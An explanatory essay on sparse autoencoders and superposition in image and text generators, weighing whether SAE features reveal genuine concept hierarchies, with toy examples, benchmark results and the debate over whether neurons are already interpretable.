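# Sparse autoencoders and concept hierarchies in image and text generators

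## Dense activations, sparse features and the meanings of hierarchy

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that rewrites the internal numbers of a larger one as a combination of a few units from a large dictionary. Researchers use SAEs on language models, which write text, and diffusion models, which make pictures. Many of the units respond to something a person can name. For example, Anthropic found a unit in its language model Claude 3 Sonnet that is active when text mentions the Golden Gate Bridge in English, Japanese, Chinese or Greek.

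Some researchers hold that the units also form hierarchies, with broad concepts above narrow ones or wholes above their parts, and that favoring few active units reveals this order, which is hidden in the original activations. In *Beyond the Black Box*, Kong, Xie and colleagues (2025) argue this for text-to-image models. They report extracting the models' "innate hierarchical concept graphs" and prove a theorem meant to explain why sparsity makes such graphs recoverable. A graph extracted with an SAE may reflect how the generator works, as "innate" implies, or how researchers set up the SAE.

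### What an activation is

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a fixed-length list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. *Low-Rank Adapting Models for Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) writes this step as $x_i = h_i(x_{i-1})$, where layer $i$ computes new vectors from those of the previous layer. A token's activation at a layer is the vector that the layer computes for it. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, mainly studied two small models whose activations contain 512 and 1,024 numbers. At 512 numbers per token, a 100-token passage produces 51,200 numbers at every layer.

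A diffusion model makes a picture by removing noise. In training, the network sees real pictures mixed with random noise and learns to remove it. To make a new picture, the program starts from pure noise and runs the network many times, removing a little more noise each time. *Residualized Temporal Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Diffusion Models* (2026) explains that Stable Diffusion does this on a compressed version of the image instead of on the pixels, and that the text prompt guides every run. Each run has an index, called the timestep. In the experiments on Stable Diffusion 1.4, a 2022 model that much of this research uses, a higher timestep means more noise, so timestep 899 comes near the start of generation and timestep 100 near the end.

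Each activation in an image generator belongs to a particular block of the network, timestep and location in the image. In *One-Step is Enough*, Surkov, Wendler and colleagues (2024) studied SDXL Turbo, a faster relative of Stable Diffusion that needs only one to four steps. Each block they examined outputs a 16 × 16 grid of locations, with a vector of 1,280 numbers at each location. They recorded the change the block made to each vector, to isolate that block's contribution, and treated the change at one location the way language researchers treat the vector of one token. From 1.5 million prompts, they collected 384 million of these vectors per block.

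### Why the numbers resist reading

An activation is a dense representation, meaning that most of its numbers are non-zero and each helps encode many concepts. The obvious way to interpret it is to pick a single neuron, find the inputs that raise its value most, and look for what they have in common.

Occasionally a neuron has one clear meaning, as with those in image classifiers that respond to curves and little else. But Anthropic's *Decomposing language models into understandable components* describes a neuron in a small language model that is active for academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text, and another in an older vision model that responds to the faces of cats and the fronts of cars. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic. The same problem appears when tracing an SAE unit back to neurons. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity*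 starts with a unit that is active on the word "God" and looks at the neuron that contributes most to it. An automatic description of that neuron mentions non-English text with accented letters, but not religion.

*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) gives two reasons for this. The first is that in some parts of a network, the individual positions in the vector have no special status. If we rotate every activation in the same way and undo the rotation in the weights that read it next, the positions hold different numbers but the network's outputs stay the same. This makes a single position a poor place to look for a concept. Elhage and colleagues look for concepts in directions instead. In their account, each concept adds its own direction to the activation, scaled by how strongly the concept is present, and the contributions of several concepts add up.

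Their other reason is that a network can store many more concepts than it has dimensions. A space of $d$ dimensions has room for only $d$ directions at right angles to one another, but the number of nearly perpendicular directions it can hold grows exponentially with $d$. Storing concepts along these directions is called superposition. It causes some interference, since a concept that is present also produces a faint signal for concepts with overlapping directions, so it is useful only if concepts are rarely present together. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) expresses this regime as a chain of inequalities, with far fewer active concepts than neurons and far fewer neurons than concepts.

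Elhage and colleagues showed the effect in tiny networks that had to compress five artificial concepts into two numbers and then recover them. When all five concepts were always present, the network kept the two most important ones, in directions at right angles, and dropped the rest. When each concept was absent 80 per cent of the time, it kept four, as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90 per cent, it kept all five, arranged like the corners of a pentagon. They wrote that it was very unclear how much of this carries over to full-sized networks.

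### Three concepts in two dimensions

The smallest interesting case is three concepts in an activation of two numbers. If the three are equally important and equally rare, the best arrangement is an equilateral triangle, according to Elhage and colleagues. Call the concepts dog, grass and ball, and give them unit vectors 120 degrees apart:

$$u_1 = (1,\ 0), \qquad u_2 = \left(-\tfrac12,\ \tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right), \qquad u_3 = \left(-\tfrac12,\ -\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right).$$

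The first of the two numbers goes up for a dog and down for grass or a ball, so it is already polysemantic. The three vectors also sum to zero, and this has an awkward consequence. Suppose a picture shows a dog on grass, with the activation $u_1 + u_2$. Adding any multiple $t$ of zero changes nothing:

$$u_1 + u_2 = u_1 + u_2 + t\,(u_1 + u_2 + u_3) = (1+t)\,u_1 + (1+t)\,u_2 + t\,u_3.$$

Every $t \ge 0$ gives a code, a list of non-negative strengths, that reproduces the activation exactly. At $t = 0$ the code is $(1, 1, 0)$, which means dog and grass but no ball. At $t = 1$ it is $(2, 2, 1)$, which doubles the strengths of dog and grass and adds a ball. Even someone who knows all three directions cannot choose between these codes from the activation alone.

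If codes can't contain negative numbers, a preference for sparsity selects $t = 0$, which uses two concepts while every other code uses three. Minimizing the sum of the strengths, $2 + 3t$, gives the same result. If negative numbers were allowed, $t = -1$ would be sparser still, because it gives $(0, 0, -1)$, a single term that reads as "minus one ball". The encoder that Cunningham and colleagues used prevents this by setting negative values to zero.

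The sparse code can still be wrong. If the picture actually contained a dog and grass, each at strength 1.2, and a ball at strength 0.2, its activation would be the same, and the sparse code would miss the ball. A picture with all three concepts at equal strength has an activation of zero, the same as a picture with none of them. Sparsity adds the assumption that few concepts are present at once, and the code recovers the original concepts when that assumption holds.

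### The sparse autoencoder

In the toy case the directions were given. An SAE has to find them as well, from nothing except a large pile of activations. Let an activation $x$ have $d$ numbers and let the dictionary have $m$ units, with $m$ much larger than $d$. In the standard form, which Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, take as their baseline, an encoder computes the code and a decoder rebuilds the activation from it:

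$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b) + b_{\text{enc}}\big), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b.$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The code $z$ has $m$ entries, and each column of the matrix $W_{\text{dec}}$ is a direction $d_i$ in the model's activation space, so the reconstruction is a weighted sum, $\hat{x} = b + \sum_i z_i d_i$. A feature is one of the $m$ units, with its activation strength $z_i$ and its direction $d_i$.

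Training adjusts the two matrices and the two offsets $b$ and $b_{\text{enc}}$ to make a loss small:

$$L = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1.$$

The first term is the reconstruction loss, the squared distance between the activation and its copy. The second, the L1 penalty, is $\lambda$ times the sum of the strengths in the code, the same kind of sum as the total $2 + 3t$ that distinguished the codes in the triangle. Cunningham and colleagues also fix the length of the directions. Otherwise the SAE could reduce the penalty without becoming any sparser, by lengthening the directions and shrinking the strengths.

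The L1 penalty has a side effect. Suppose the activation is exactly $u_1$ and the SAE has the right direction. With strength $z$ the loss is $(1 - z)^2 + \lambda z$, which is smallest at $z = 1 - \lambda/2$. The correct answer is 1, so the penalty makes every concept look weaker than it is. Gao and colleagues avoid this with a different rule, TopK:

$$z = \mathrm{TopK}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b)\big).$$

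The encoder keeps the $K$ largest entries and sets the rest to zero, and the loss has only the reconstruction term. The researcher picks $K$ in advance, and a smaller $K$ means a sparser code. *Low-Rank Adapting Models for Sparse Autoencoders* uses $K = 64$ on Google's language model Gemma 2 2B, and the best SAEs of Surkov and colleagues use $K = 160$ out of 5,120 features. Researchers still use both methods for image generators. *CASL* (2026) trains with an L1 penalty, while *Residualized Temporal Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Diffusion Models* uses a variant of TopK that keeps the largest entries across a whole batch of activations, so some activations may get more features than others.

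Researchers run the frozen generator on a large set of texts or prompts, store its activations, and train the SAE on them without concept labels. Afterwards, a person or another model names features based on what the inputs that activate them most strongly seem to have in common.

Dictionaries grew quickly. Anthropic's *Towards monosemanticity* decomposed a layer of 512 neurons into more than 4,000 features, and within a year Gao and colleagues had trained an SAE with 16 million features on activations of OpenAI's language model GPT-4. In large dictionaries, many features can stop responding to any input. This happened to up to 90 per cent of features in some of Gao and colleagues' runs, and to 7 per cent in their largest SAE even after they had changed the training to prevent it.

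That SAE's copy of the activation also leaves out information that GPT-4 uses. When Gao and colleagues replaced the real activation with the copy, GPT-4 predicted text about as well as a model trained with a tenth of its computing power.

Better reconstruction and greater sparsity do not show that a dictionary has found meaningful features either. Gao and colleagues point out that an infinitely large dictionary with $K = 1$ could reconstruct every activation perfectly by keeping a separate feature for each. The same problem arises in the triangle example. If we add a fourth feature in the direction of $u_1 + u_2$, the picture of a dog on grass needs one active feature instead of two. That code is sparser, but it no longer shows that the picture contains two separate things.

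Diffusion models run the same block at every timestep, so researchers must also choose whether to share an SAE across timesteps. Surkov and colleagues trained one SAE per block. Tinaz, Fabian and Soltanolkotabi (2025), in *Emergence and Evolution of Interpretable Concepts in Diffusion Models*, trained a separate one for each combination of block and timestep. *SharedSAE* (2026) uses a single dictionary across blocks and timesteps. The choice matters for hierarchies because, with separate dictionaries, feature 3,000 at one timestep does not correspond to feature 3,000 at the next, and researchers need a further procedure to link features across timesteps.

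### Steering and switching off

If a feature is active on pictures of cats, that is a correlation. To find out whether the generator uses the feature's direction, researchers change the activation in the middle of a run and see what happens to the output. Steering adds the direction with a chosen strength $\alpha$, or subtracts it if $\alpha$ is negative:

$$x' = x + \alpha\, d_i.$$

The rest of the network then runs as usual on $x'$. Surkov and colleagues let the strength vary across the picture, so a user can paint a feature into one region and leave the rest alone. Kong and colleagues put the changed activation back at the timestep they took it from.

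Switching a feature off means subtracting only its contribution from the activation, $x' = x - z_i d_i$. Setting $z_i$ to zero in the code and passing the decoder's output to the generator would also discard everything the SAE failed to reconstruct, and nobody could tell which of the two changes had altered the output. Tinaz and colleagues edit the activation directly for this reason. Cunningham and colleagues give an example from text. When they removed a feature that is active on apostrophes, the token whose score fell most was "s", which often follows an apostrophe in English.

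Interventions of this kind are the best evidence that a feature matters to the generator, but they can also change how strongly later layers detect other features. In the triangle, switching off grass turns $u_1 + u_2$ into $u_1$. The activation's component along the dog direction rises from ½ to 1, so the dog appears twice as strong to a later layer that measures this component. In a real network, the directions are much closer to right angles and the effect is smaller, but there are thousands of directions.

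### Three things that go by the name of hierarchy

An is-a hierarchy orders concepts from general to specific, as in animal, dog, poodle. In each pair, the broader concept is the parent and the narrower one is the child. A picture that contains a poodle contains a dog, so the child's presence implies the parent's, but not the reverse. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?* (Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues, 2026) turns this into a testable requirement for SAEs: the parent feature should be active whenever the child feature is. SAEs often violate this requirement through feature absorption, in which a general feature fails to fire because a more specific one has taken over its direction. The paper's definition of hierarchy is somewhat broader than the strict one, since it places "tennis racket" under "tennis", although a racket is not a kind of tennis.

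A part-whole hierarchy orders concepts by composition, such as face, eye and pupil. An eye is part of a face, not a kind of face. The whole usually implies its parts, since a face seen from the front has eyes, but a close-up of an eye may not show the face around it. Location is the natural evidence for this kind of hierarchy, because the region where the eye feature is active should lie inside the region where the face feature is active. Kong and colleagues' main example is of this type, with one feature for a cat's whole face and others for its eyes and mouth.

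The coarse-to-fine order is an order in time. Tinaz and colleagues changed features at different stages of denoising in Stable Diffusion 1.4. Early on, they could move objects around the picture. By the middle stage, the layout had settled, but they could still change the style. At the end, they could change only small details of texture. This order doesn't make style a kind of layout or a part of one. Early timesteps also don't correspond to general concepts, because a prompt that asks for a poodle gives the network the word "poodle" from the first step.

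These meanings of hierarchy are easy to confuse, especially in work on images. Kong and colleagues identify high timesteps with abstract concepts and low timesteps with concrete ones, and they train their SAEs at timesteps 899, 500 and 100. Each timestep is one level of the resulting graph, so the graph would have three levels whatever features the SAEs learned. They did find a coarse-to-fine order, since the features at timestep 899 cover whole objects and those at timestep 100 cover details. Separate evidence is needed to show that a given face feature is the parent of a given eye feature.

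### Four questions

The claim that sparse autoencoders reveal hidden hierarchies of concepts has four parts, and they can come apart:

1. Are features easier to interpret than neurons?
2. Do features stand in hierarchical relations to one another?
3. Is sparsity what reveals those relations?
4. Do the relations belong to the model, or to the autoencoder and its data?

Readable features might not form a hierarchy. For example, features for apostrophes and the Golden Gate Bridge are both easy to name, but neither concept includes the other. Grandien and colleagues criticize the evidence for hierarchies for relying heavily on illustrations, and a well-chosen illustration can make almost any pair of features look like parent and child. Testing for a hierarchy requires defining a relation, such as "the parent is active whenever the child is", and counting how often it holds across the whole dictionary.

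Crediting sparsity with uncovering a hierarchy requires a comparison, such as the same activations with a larger $K$ or no penalty, or a method that looks for the hierarchy directly in the dense representation. Grandien and colleagues cite Park and colleagues, who took the latter approach and studied the geometry of hierarchical concepts in the representation space. If a hierarchy is visible there, sparsity may have made it easier to read but did not uncover it.

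The hardest question is whether the concepts an SAE finds belong to the model. *Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) shows that each type of SAE assumes something about how concepts lie in activation space. A ReLU SAE assumes that a flat boundary can separate each concept from the others. A TopK SAE assumes that concepts differ in angle and all need the same number of dimensions. SAEs tend to miss concepts that violate their assumptions, so two SAEs can find different concepts in the same model. The data can also affect which concepts are found. In an example from Kong and colleagues, if knights and horses always appear together, a learner will fuse them into one concept, and no amount of sparsity will separate them.

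Training a second SAE on the same model often produces different features. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation. Many concepts lie along curves or surfaces instead of single directions. The days of the week, for instance, form a loop. An SAE can cover this loop with a handful of features that each respond to one stretch of it. There are many equally good ways to divide the loop, so different runs can produce different features from the same geometry. Although the loop is in the model, the divisions come from the SAE, and any parent-child links drawn between the pieces might come from the SAE too.

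## Comparing single neurons with sparse features

The belief that sparse features are easier to interpret than neurons rests largely on two 2023 papers about small language models. The evidence came mainly from a human rater in Anthropic's *Towards monosemanticity* and from automated scoring in the paper by Cunningham and colleagues.

### A human rater and an automated one

Astral Codex Ten reports that Anthropic's researchers trained dictionaries of roughly 2,000 to 100,000 features for their one-layer model of 512 neurons. They compared the neurons with features from the dictionary of about 4,000. A rater looked at texts on which a unit was active, without knowing whether it was a neuron or a feature, and scored it from 0 to 14. A high score required a confident, specific explanation that fitted both the texts and the tokens the unit made more likely. The median feature scored 12, while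 the median neuron scored 0, which means the rater could not form any hypothesis about it.

A gap of 12 points under blind rating is too large to attribute to the rater's personal preference, although the evidence is limited to one rater and a one-layer model.

It might seem simpler to skip the SAE and train a language model whose own neurons are rarely active. Anthropic's researchers considered this and gave it up, because training can favor neurons with several meanings even where superposition is impossible. Take a network with one neuron, which is either on or off, and four equally common cues, each always followed by its own word. Training minimizes the average of $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability that the network gave to the correct word. If the neuron is on for one cue only, the network gets that cue exactly right, but has to divide its bet among three words the rest of the time:

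$$\tfrac14 \cdot 0 + \tfrac34 \ln 3 \approx 0.82.$$

If the neuron is on for two of the cues, the network always has two words to choose between, and the loss is $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$. This is lower, so training produces a neuron with two unrelated meanings. This is one reason to apply sparsity afterwards, in an SAE, whose loss measures how well it rebuilds the activation rather than how well it predicts the next word.

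Cunningham and colleagues used the scoring method from OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models*. GPT-4 reads examples of text on which a unit is active and writes a short explanation. A model then predicts from the explanation alone how active the unit will be on other text, and the score measures how closely the predictions match the unit's actual activity. Cunningham and colleagues scored SAE features, single positions in the activation, random directions, and directions from two standard statistical methods. The SAE features scored highest, most clearly in the early layers.

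This is weaker evidence about neurons than it seems, because most of their activations came from the vector that passes between layers. The individual positions in that vector have no special status, as Elhage and colleagues explained. It is easier for a sparse feature to outperform one of these arbitrary positions than a neuron, whose value the network computes separately. In *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation*, Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues (2026) still found that no quantitative comparison had examined how concepts activate the two kinds of unit, although earlier work suggested that SAEs give units with a single meaning.

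Features also turned out to be vaguer than they first seemed. *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* gives the example of a feature that researchers took to mean "God". It might also be active on any vaguely religious or awe-inspiring text, or on text with no logical connection to God.

### Readable features from a network that has learned nothing

A good score could reflect the text instead of the model. To control for this, researchers train an SAE on the activations of a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, with random weights. This network has learned nothing, so any interpretable features must come from the text or the architecture.

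SAEs trained on transformers with random weights can get automated interpretability scores similar to those of SAEs for trained transformers. A token always enters the network as the same vector, and random layers scramble this vector without erasing it. An SAE can therefore find a feature for the word "man" in a network that hasn't learned what the word means. Such a feature is trivial to explain, so it gets a high score.

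People who look at the features can often tell whether they came from a trained network or a random one. In an informal version of the experiment on Pythia-70M, one of the small models that Cunningham and colleagues used, the best features from the random network each responded to a single token. Most of the others were active on more than a tenth of all tokens, with no obvious pattern. When the researchers kept the trained table that turns tokens into vectors and randomized everything after it, they found features for small groups of words such as "make", "makes" and "making". Features from the fully trained network looked much better.

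So some SAE features do come from what the model has learned, but an average score may not show how many. The random network's success has two possible explanations. Text may already consist of many elements that each appear rarely, and a random network may preserve this structure. Or the random network may itself create overlapping directions that an SAE can separate. If the first explanation is right, a relation between features can also come from the text, since "make" and "making" are related in English regardless of the network.

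Critics of SAEs make a related point with a thought experiment. Imagine a network that draws any animal from fifty numbers, such as furriness, size and tail length. An SAE trained on these numbers would probably find a giraffe feature and an elephant feature, since people ask for particular animals, and a larger dictionary might add a fat giraffe. But the network has no giraffe variable. If someone sets the numbers to suit a unicorn, the network draws one, even though its training data contained no unicorns. An is-a hierarchy with "giraffe" above "fat giraffe" would be readable but would play no part in how the network draws.

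Defenders of SAEs reply that a language model is different because it can do a huge number of things but does only a few of them at once. It doesn't need a number that tracks an animal's height while it is writing Latin, so it can reuse the same dimensions for different tasks, and the sparsity is real. That seems right about sparsity across tasks, but the objection still applies within a single task, such as drawing animals.

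### Moving features between pictures

Interventions are less likely to mislead than scores, because their results depend on what the generator does with a direction. Surkov and colleagues used them to compare features with neurons in SDXL Turbo. They chose the four blocks with the most effect on the picture from the eleven that take in the prompt. These blocks are named down.2.1, mid.0, up.0.0 and up.0.1 for their positions in a network that first shrinks the grid of image locations and then enlarges it. The researchers worked out what a feature did by looking at pictures in which it was highly active and at what changed when they added or subtracted it.

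The researchers also built a benchmark, RIEBench, in which they generate two pictures from the same noise, using prompts that differ in one respect, such as "a cute little pig with big eyes" and the same phrase with "bunny" in place of "pig". A segmentation program marks the pig in one picture and the bunny in the other. Then they generate one of the pictures again, subtracting some of its features inside the marked region and adding some from the other picture.

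They had to decide which features to move. Let $s_\rho$ be the average strength of feature $\rho$ inside the marked region, in the source picture (src), which supplies the features, or in the target picture (tgt), which receives them. Each feature gets the rank score

$$\gamma_\rho = \frac{s_\rho^{\text{src}}}{\sum_{\rho'} s_{\rho'}^{\text{src}}} - \frac{s_\rho^{\text{tgt}}}{\sum_{\rho'} s_{\rho'}^{\text{tgt}}}.$$

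If the pig is the source, a feature ranks high when it makes up a larger share of the pig's code than of the bunny's. Features for eyes, which both animals have, mostly cancel out.

The researchers ranked neurons in a similar way, with 51,200 neurons per block compared with 5,120 features. In a third method, they added the source's whole dense vectors in the marked region and subtracted the target's, without selecting individual units. They measured how much each edited picture differed from the original and how well it matched the other prompt. The test covered 296 pairs of prompts and nine kinds of edit, from changing a color to deleting an object.

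For the same amount of change to the picture, edits made with SAE features matched the new prompt better than either alternative in eight of the nine categories. The exception was deletion, where the object often moved to another part of the picture instead of disappearing.

This is good evidence that the features are useful for making edits, but weak evidence that they revealed anything hidden in the dense vectors. Surkov and colleagues call the dense method highly effective, and neurons also covered a good range of edits. As the researchers moved more features at full strength, the result necessarily approached that of the dense method, because the features add up to the dense vector, apart from what the SAE failed to reconstruct. The SAE lets researchers stop partway and move some of the pig's features without the rest.

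The ranking also suggested what each block does. For changes of color, material, background and style, most of the selected features came from up.0.1. For other edits, such as changing an object or its pose, most came from up.0.0. Features from mid.0 had little effect. The ranking seldom selected features from down.2.1, even though they strongly changed the composition in manual experiments. This is probably because the two runs share their noise and nearly all their words, so the two pictures have similar compositions and there is little difference to rank.

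Surkov and colleagues suggest that down.2.1 determines the composition, up.0.0 adds details, and up.0.1 fills in color and texture. This coarse-to-fine order across the blocks of a single denoising step parallels the order that other researchers found across timesteps. However, finding it did not require an SAE, because the levels are parts of the architecture and, as Surkov and colleagues acknowledge, users of the model already knew about the composition and style blocks.

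Without further training, the same SAEs also reconstructed activations well throughout SDXL Turbo's four-step process and that of the slower SDXL base model. After the first few steps, the active features changed little from one step to the next. At least in these models, different stages of denoising do not use entirely different sets of concepts.

### The case that neurons are already readable

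All this work starts from the premise that neurons are a poor unit to study. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire, argued that this premise is wrong, though he had helped to establish it. He and other researchers had presented the neuron that responds to cat faces and car fronts as a clear example of polysemanticity, and he started the OpenAI project whose scoring method Cunningham and colleagues used.

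He now says the cat-and-car neuron detects a V shape. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* says it also responds to foxes and pool tables, but not to a dobermann's face or a snail's shell. According to Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions*, Cammarata later revised the essay to clarify that the neuron does still detect cats and cars, which share the V shape.

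The neuron belongs to InceptionV1, an image classifier from 2014 whose last layer had almost no neurons that researchers could easily interpret. Cammarata attributes this to the architecture. He retrained the model with later design improvements but the same size and training data, and reports that 99 to 100 per cent of the neurons in that layer became easy to interpret. He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes, and found that a neuron covering many kinds of car in a small version was replaced by separate neurons for specific cars in a large one. This resembles feature splitting in SAEs, where a larger dictionary replaces one broad feature with several narrow ones, but it occurs in the network's own neurons.

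Cammarata explains most of the remaining mixtures by what he calls recursive generalization. During training, a neuron that detects one thing begins to detect related things, and then things related to those. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself". Each step makes sense given the last, although the first and last meanings have nothing visible in common. Superposition would instead predict that a neuron's meanings are unrelated and share the neuron only because they rarely occur together. These meanings do not form a concept hierarchy in any of the usual senses, since "do it yourself" is neither a kind of "iy" nor a part of it.

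In 2023, the OpenAI project used GPT-4 to write and score an explanation for each of the 307,200 neurons in the language model GPT-2 XL. Just over 1,000 explanations scored at least 0.8. Cammarata writes that about 1.7 per cent of the neurons were interpretable by the project's most generous measure. Hindustan Times reports that Cammarata, using current AI tools, now finds one main meaning in about 70 per cent of a random sample of 500 neurons from the same model.

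GPT-2 XL has not changed in the meantime, so the whole rise from 1.7 to 70 per cent comes from better tools and a different standard. The sample of 500 neurons is large enough to put the 70 per cent figure within about four percentage points.

In Qwen3-32B, a much larger and newer model, a neuron can take positive or negative values, and each sign is a "neuron pole". Cammarata estimates that roughly 90 per cent of these poles have one main job, about 7 per cent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 per cent remain unexplained. A neuron with one job when positive and an unrelated job when negative counts as two poles with one job each.

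He acknowledges that how clean a neuron looks depends heavily on whether weak activations are counted, since these add related meanings. A neuron for Donald Trump is weakly active on MAGA hats and on people around Trump, and one for the Titanic is weakly active on other voyages and on steam engines. Some apparent exceptions came from the tools. The Titanic neuron seemed to have unrelated functions because one tool looked only at the preceding text and missed that the neuron often detects that the word "boat" comes next. In another case, quoted by the blogger thezvi in *I Can See Everything*, a neuron for "pr" was also active on strings of encoded characters, which decoded to words with "pr".

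Reactions ranged from calling the essay a major moment in the history of science to calling it a hunch. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* reports that Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, found the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability". He thinks Cammarata defines a single meaning too loosely and that several of the examples still look polysemantic. *Media Monitor* (2026), summarizing an article in MIT Technology Review, reports that Chris Potts of Stanford considers the essay little more than a hunch, and that Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that we understand less than 0.01 per cent of the inner workings of leading models. thezvi thinks the work is solid but warns that the figures in the jump from 1.7 to 90 per cent are not directly comparable.

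Nanda's complaint about loose definitions seems to me the hardest to answer, or would if one took the 90 per cent at face value.

A clever reader can find a link between the items on many lists. *The Beauty of Something Grown*, a sympathetic account of the essay, describes a hypothetical neuron that responds to red sports cars, shotguns, kiwifruit, ceramic tiles and insulin, and links them by noting that Italy manufactures or grows them all. Such a link is informative only if it predicts how the neuron will respond to new inputs. "V shape" meets this standard because it correctly rules out the dobermann, but "grew out of 'iy'" fails because nobody could have used it to predict "do it yourself".

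In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that the neurons inside a language model's layers are as sparse a set of units as SAE features, and they used this to trace the model's computations directly through neurons. This evidence doesn't depend on anyone's interpretation of the units. If the finding holds widely, an SAE's advantage over neurons cannot be sparsity itself.

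None of this rules out superposition. *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* points out that a neuron can have several meanings without superposition, for instance when concepts lie at right angles to one another but not along the neurons. More relevant here is the converse, that a network whose neurons each have one main meaning could still store further concepts in combinations of neurons. If half the features in a dictionary 16 times the size of the activation are readable, there are eight times as many readable directions as dimensions, though the random-network control leaves open how many of them the model learned. Nanda has a similar worry about completeness. In his example, reported by Hindustan Times, a neuron for pointed objects could be part of a plan to take over the world when it is active together with a representation of socks.

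### What a linear probe can read

A linear probe detects a concept from the dense activation $x$ without using neurons or features as units. Researchers collect activations from examples with and without the concept, then fit weights $w$ and a threshold $c$. The probe classifies the concept as present when $w \cdot x > c$.

The triangle of dog, grass and ball shows how this works under superposition. Suppose each concept is either absent or present at strength 1. Neither of the activation's two numbers reveals grass by itself. The first is −½ both for grass alone and for a ball alone, and the second is zero both for a dog alone and for grass with a ball. But a probe can combine them:

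$$u_2 \cdot x = -\tfrac12 x_1 + \tfrac{\sqrt3}{2} x_2.$$

This sum is 1 for grass alone, ½ for grass with one other thing, and zero or less for every picture without grass. A threshold of ¼ classifies every picture correctly except the one with all three things, whose activation is zero. So one weighted sum can detect grass without a sparse code, even though the directions overlap and both numbers are polysemantic.

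Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, tested whether SAE features do better than this in real language models. They assembled 113 datasets, each with a yes-or-no question about a text. For the SAE method, they picked the features whose average activation differed most between the two answers and trained a classifier on them. The competing methods, including ordinary linear probes, used the dense activations. The researchers also tested conditions where a sparse code might be expected to help: few training examples, very unequal classes, wrong labels, and test data that differed from the training data.

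The SAE method outperformed standard methods on some datasets, but adding it to the set of standard methods brought no consistent improvement. SAEs looked promising for spotting mislabeled data and misleading correlations, but the researchers then got similar results with simple methods without SAEs. *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* describes the same pattern in practical uses such as lie detection.

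A concept can therefore be hidden from someone who reads an activation one number at a time, yet easy to read for someone who knows what to look for. In the 2023 comparisons, SAE features were a great improvement over the neurons of a one-layer model for someone reading one number at a time. The improvement over the neurons of current models may be smaller. The probe results show that someone who already knows what to look for gains little from an SAE.

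The SAE still has one clear advantage over probes because it needs no labels. It can find concepts that nobody thought to look for, whereas someone has to think of grass before building a probe for it. This makes the SAE a good tool for exploring a model, and it is why probes cannot simply replace it in the search for hierarchies.

Kong and colleagues say that dense representations hide a hierarchy. To support this, they would need to show that probes for "face" and "eye", trained on the same dense activations, miss the relation that appears in the sparse features. It isn't enough that nobody can see the two concepts in the raw numbers.

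## Concept graphs extracted from Stable Diffusion and Gemma 2

Kong and colleagues' evidence consists of graphs connecting SAE features from different stages of denoising and tests of how those features affect the picture; they trained no such probes. They inferred the connections with the PC algorithm, a statistical method that infers causal links from a table of observations, so what the graphs can show depends on what went into the table.

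### From pictures to a table of ones and zeros

The SAEs for timesteps 899, 500 and 100 of Stable Diffusion 1.4 each have 5,120 features and $K = 10$. Each SAE took about eight hours to train on one graphics card. Each feature has a strength at each point of a 64 × 64 grid, so the researchers can display it as a heatmap over the picture.

The idea of treating stages of denoising as levels of a hierarchy goes back to *Learning Discrete Concepts in Latent Hierarchical Models* (2024), an earlier paper by some of the same researchers. In one experiment, they changed the prompt during a run of 50 steps. They used a prompt for a picture of a person for the first 10 steps, added a sketch style for the next 10, and then added wide eyes for the last 30. This method works on the generator without an SAE, but the researchers chose which words to add and when.

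To connect features across timesteps, Kong and colleagues listed the ten features with the highest average activation for each of 10,000 image captions at each timestep. They then made a table with a row for each caption and a column for each feature that appeared on any list. A cell contains 1 if the feature was on the list for that caption and 0 if not.

This table does not record where in the picture a feature was active, so the algorithm can link the eye feature to the face feature only because they tend to appear in the same pictures. Someone has to compare the heatmaps afterwards to see whether one lies inside the other.

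Small things are also at a disadvantage. If the average runs over the whole grid, a feature that covers 1 per cent of the picture has to be 100 times as strong as one that covers all of it to get the same average. Most columns also contain very few ones. In a sample of 1,000 pictures, about 1,400 different features made the top ten, so the average feature made it for only about 1 or 2 per cent of the pictures.

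### The PC algorithm on three features

The PC algorithm is named after the first names of its inventors, Peter Spirtes and Clark Glymour. It relies on independence. Two features are independent if knowing whether one is active gives no information about the other. They are independent given a third feature if this holds both among the pictures where the third is active and among those where it is not.

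Take an invented table of 1,000 pictures with features for a face, eyes and a mouth:

| Pictures | Number | Eyes active | Mouth active | Both active | Both, if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Face active | 500 | 400 | 400 | 320 | 320 |
| Face inactive | 500 | 100 | 100 | 20 | 20 |
| All | 1,000 | 500 | 500 | 340 | 250 |

PC starts by linking every pair of features. It then tests each pair without conditioning on other features and deletes the link if the two are independent. Here, independence would predict that each pair coincides in 250 pictures. Eyes and mouth coincide in 340, and the face coincides with each of them in 400, so PC keeps all three links.

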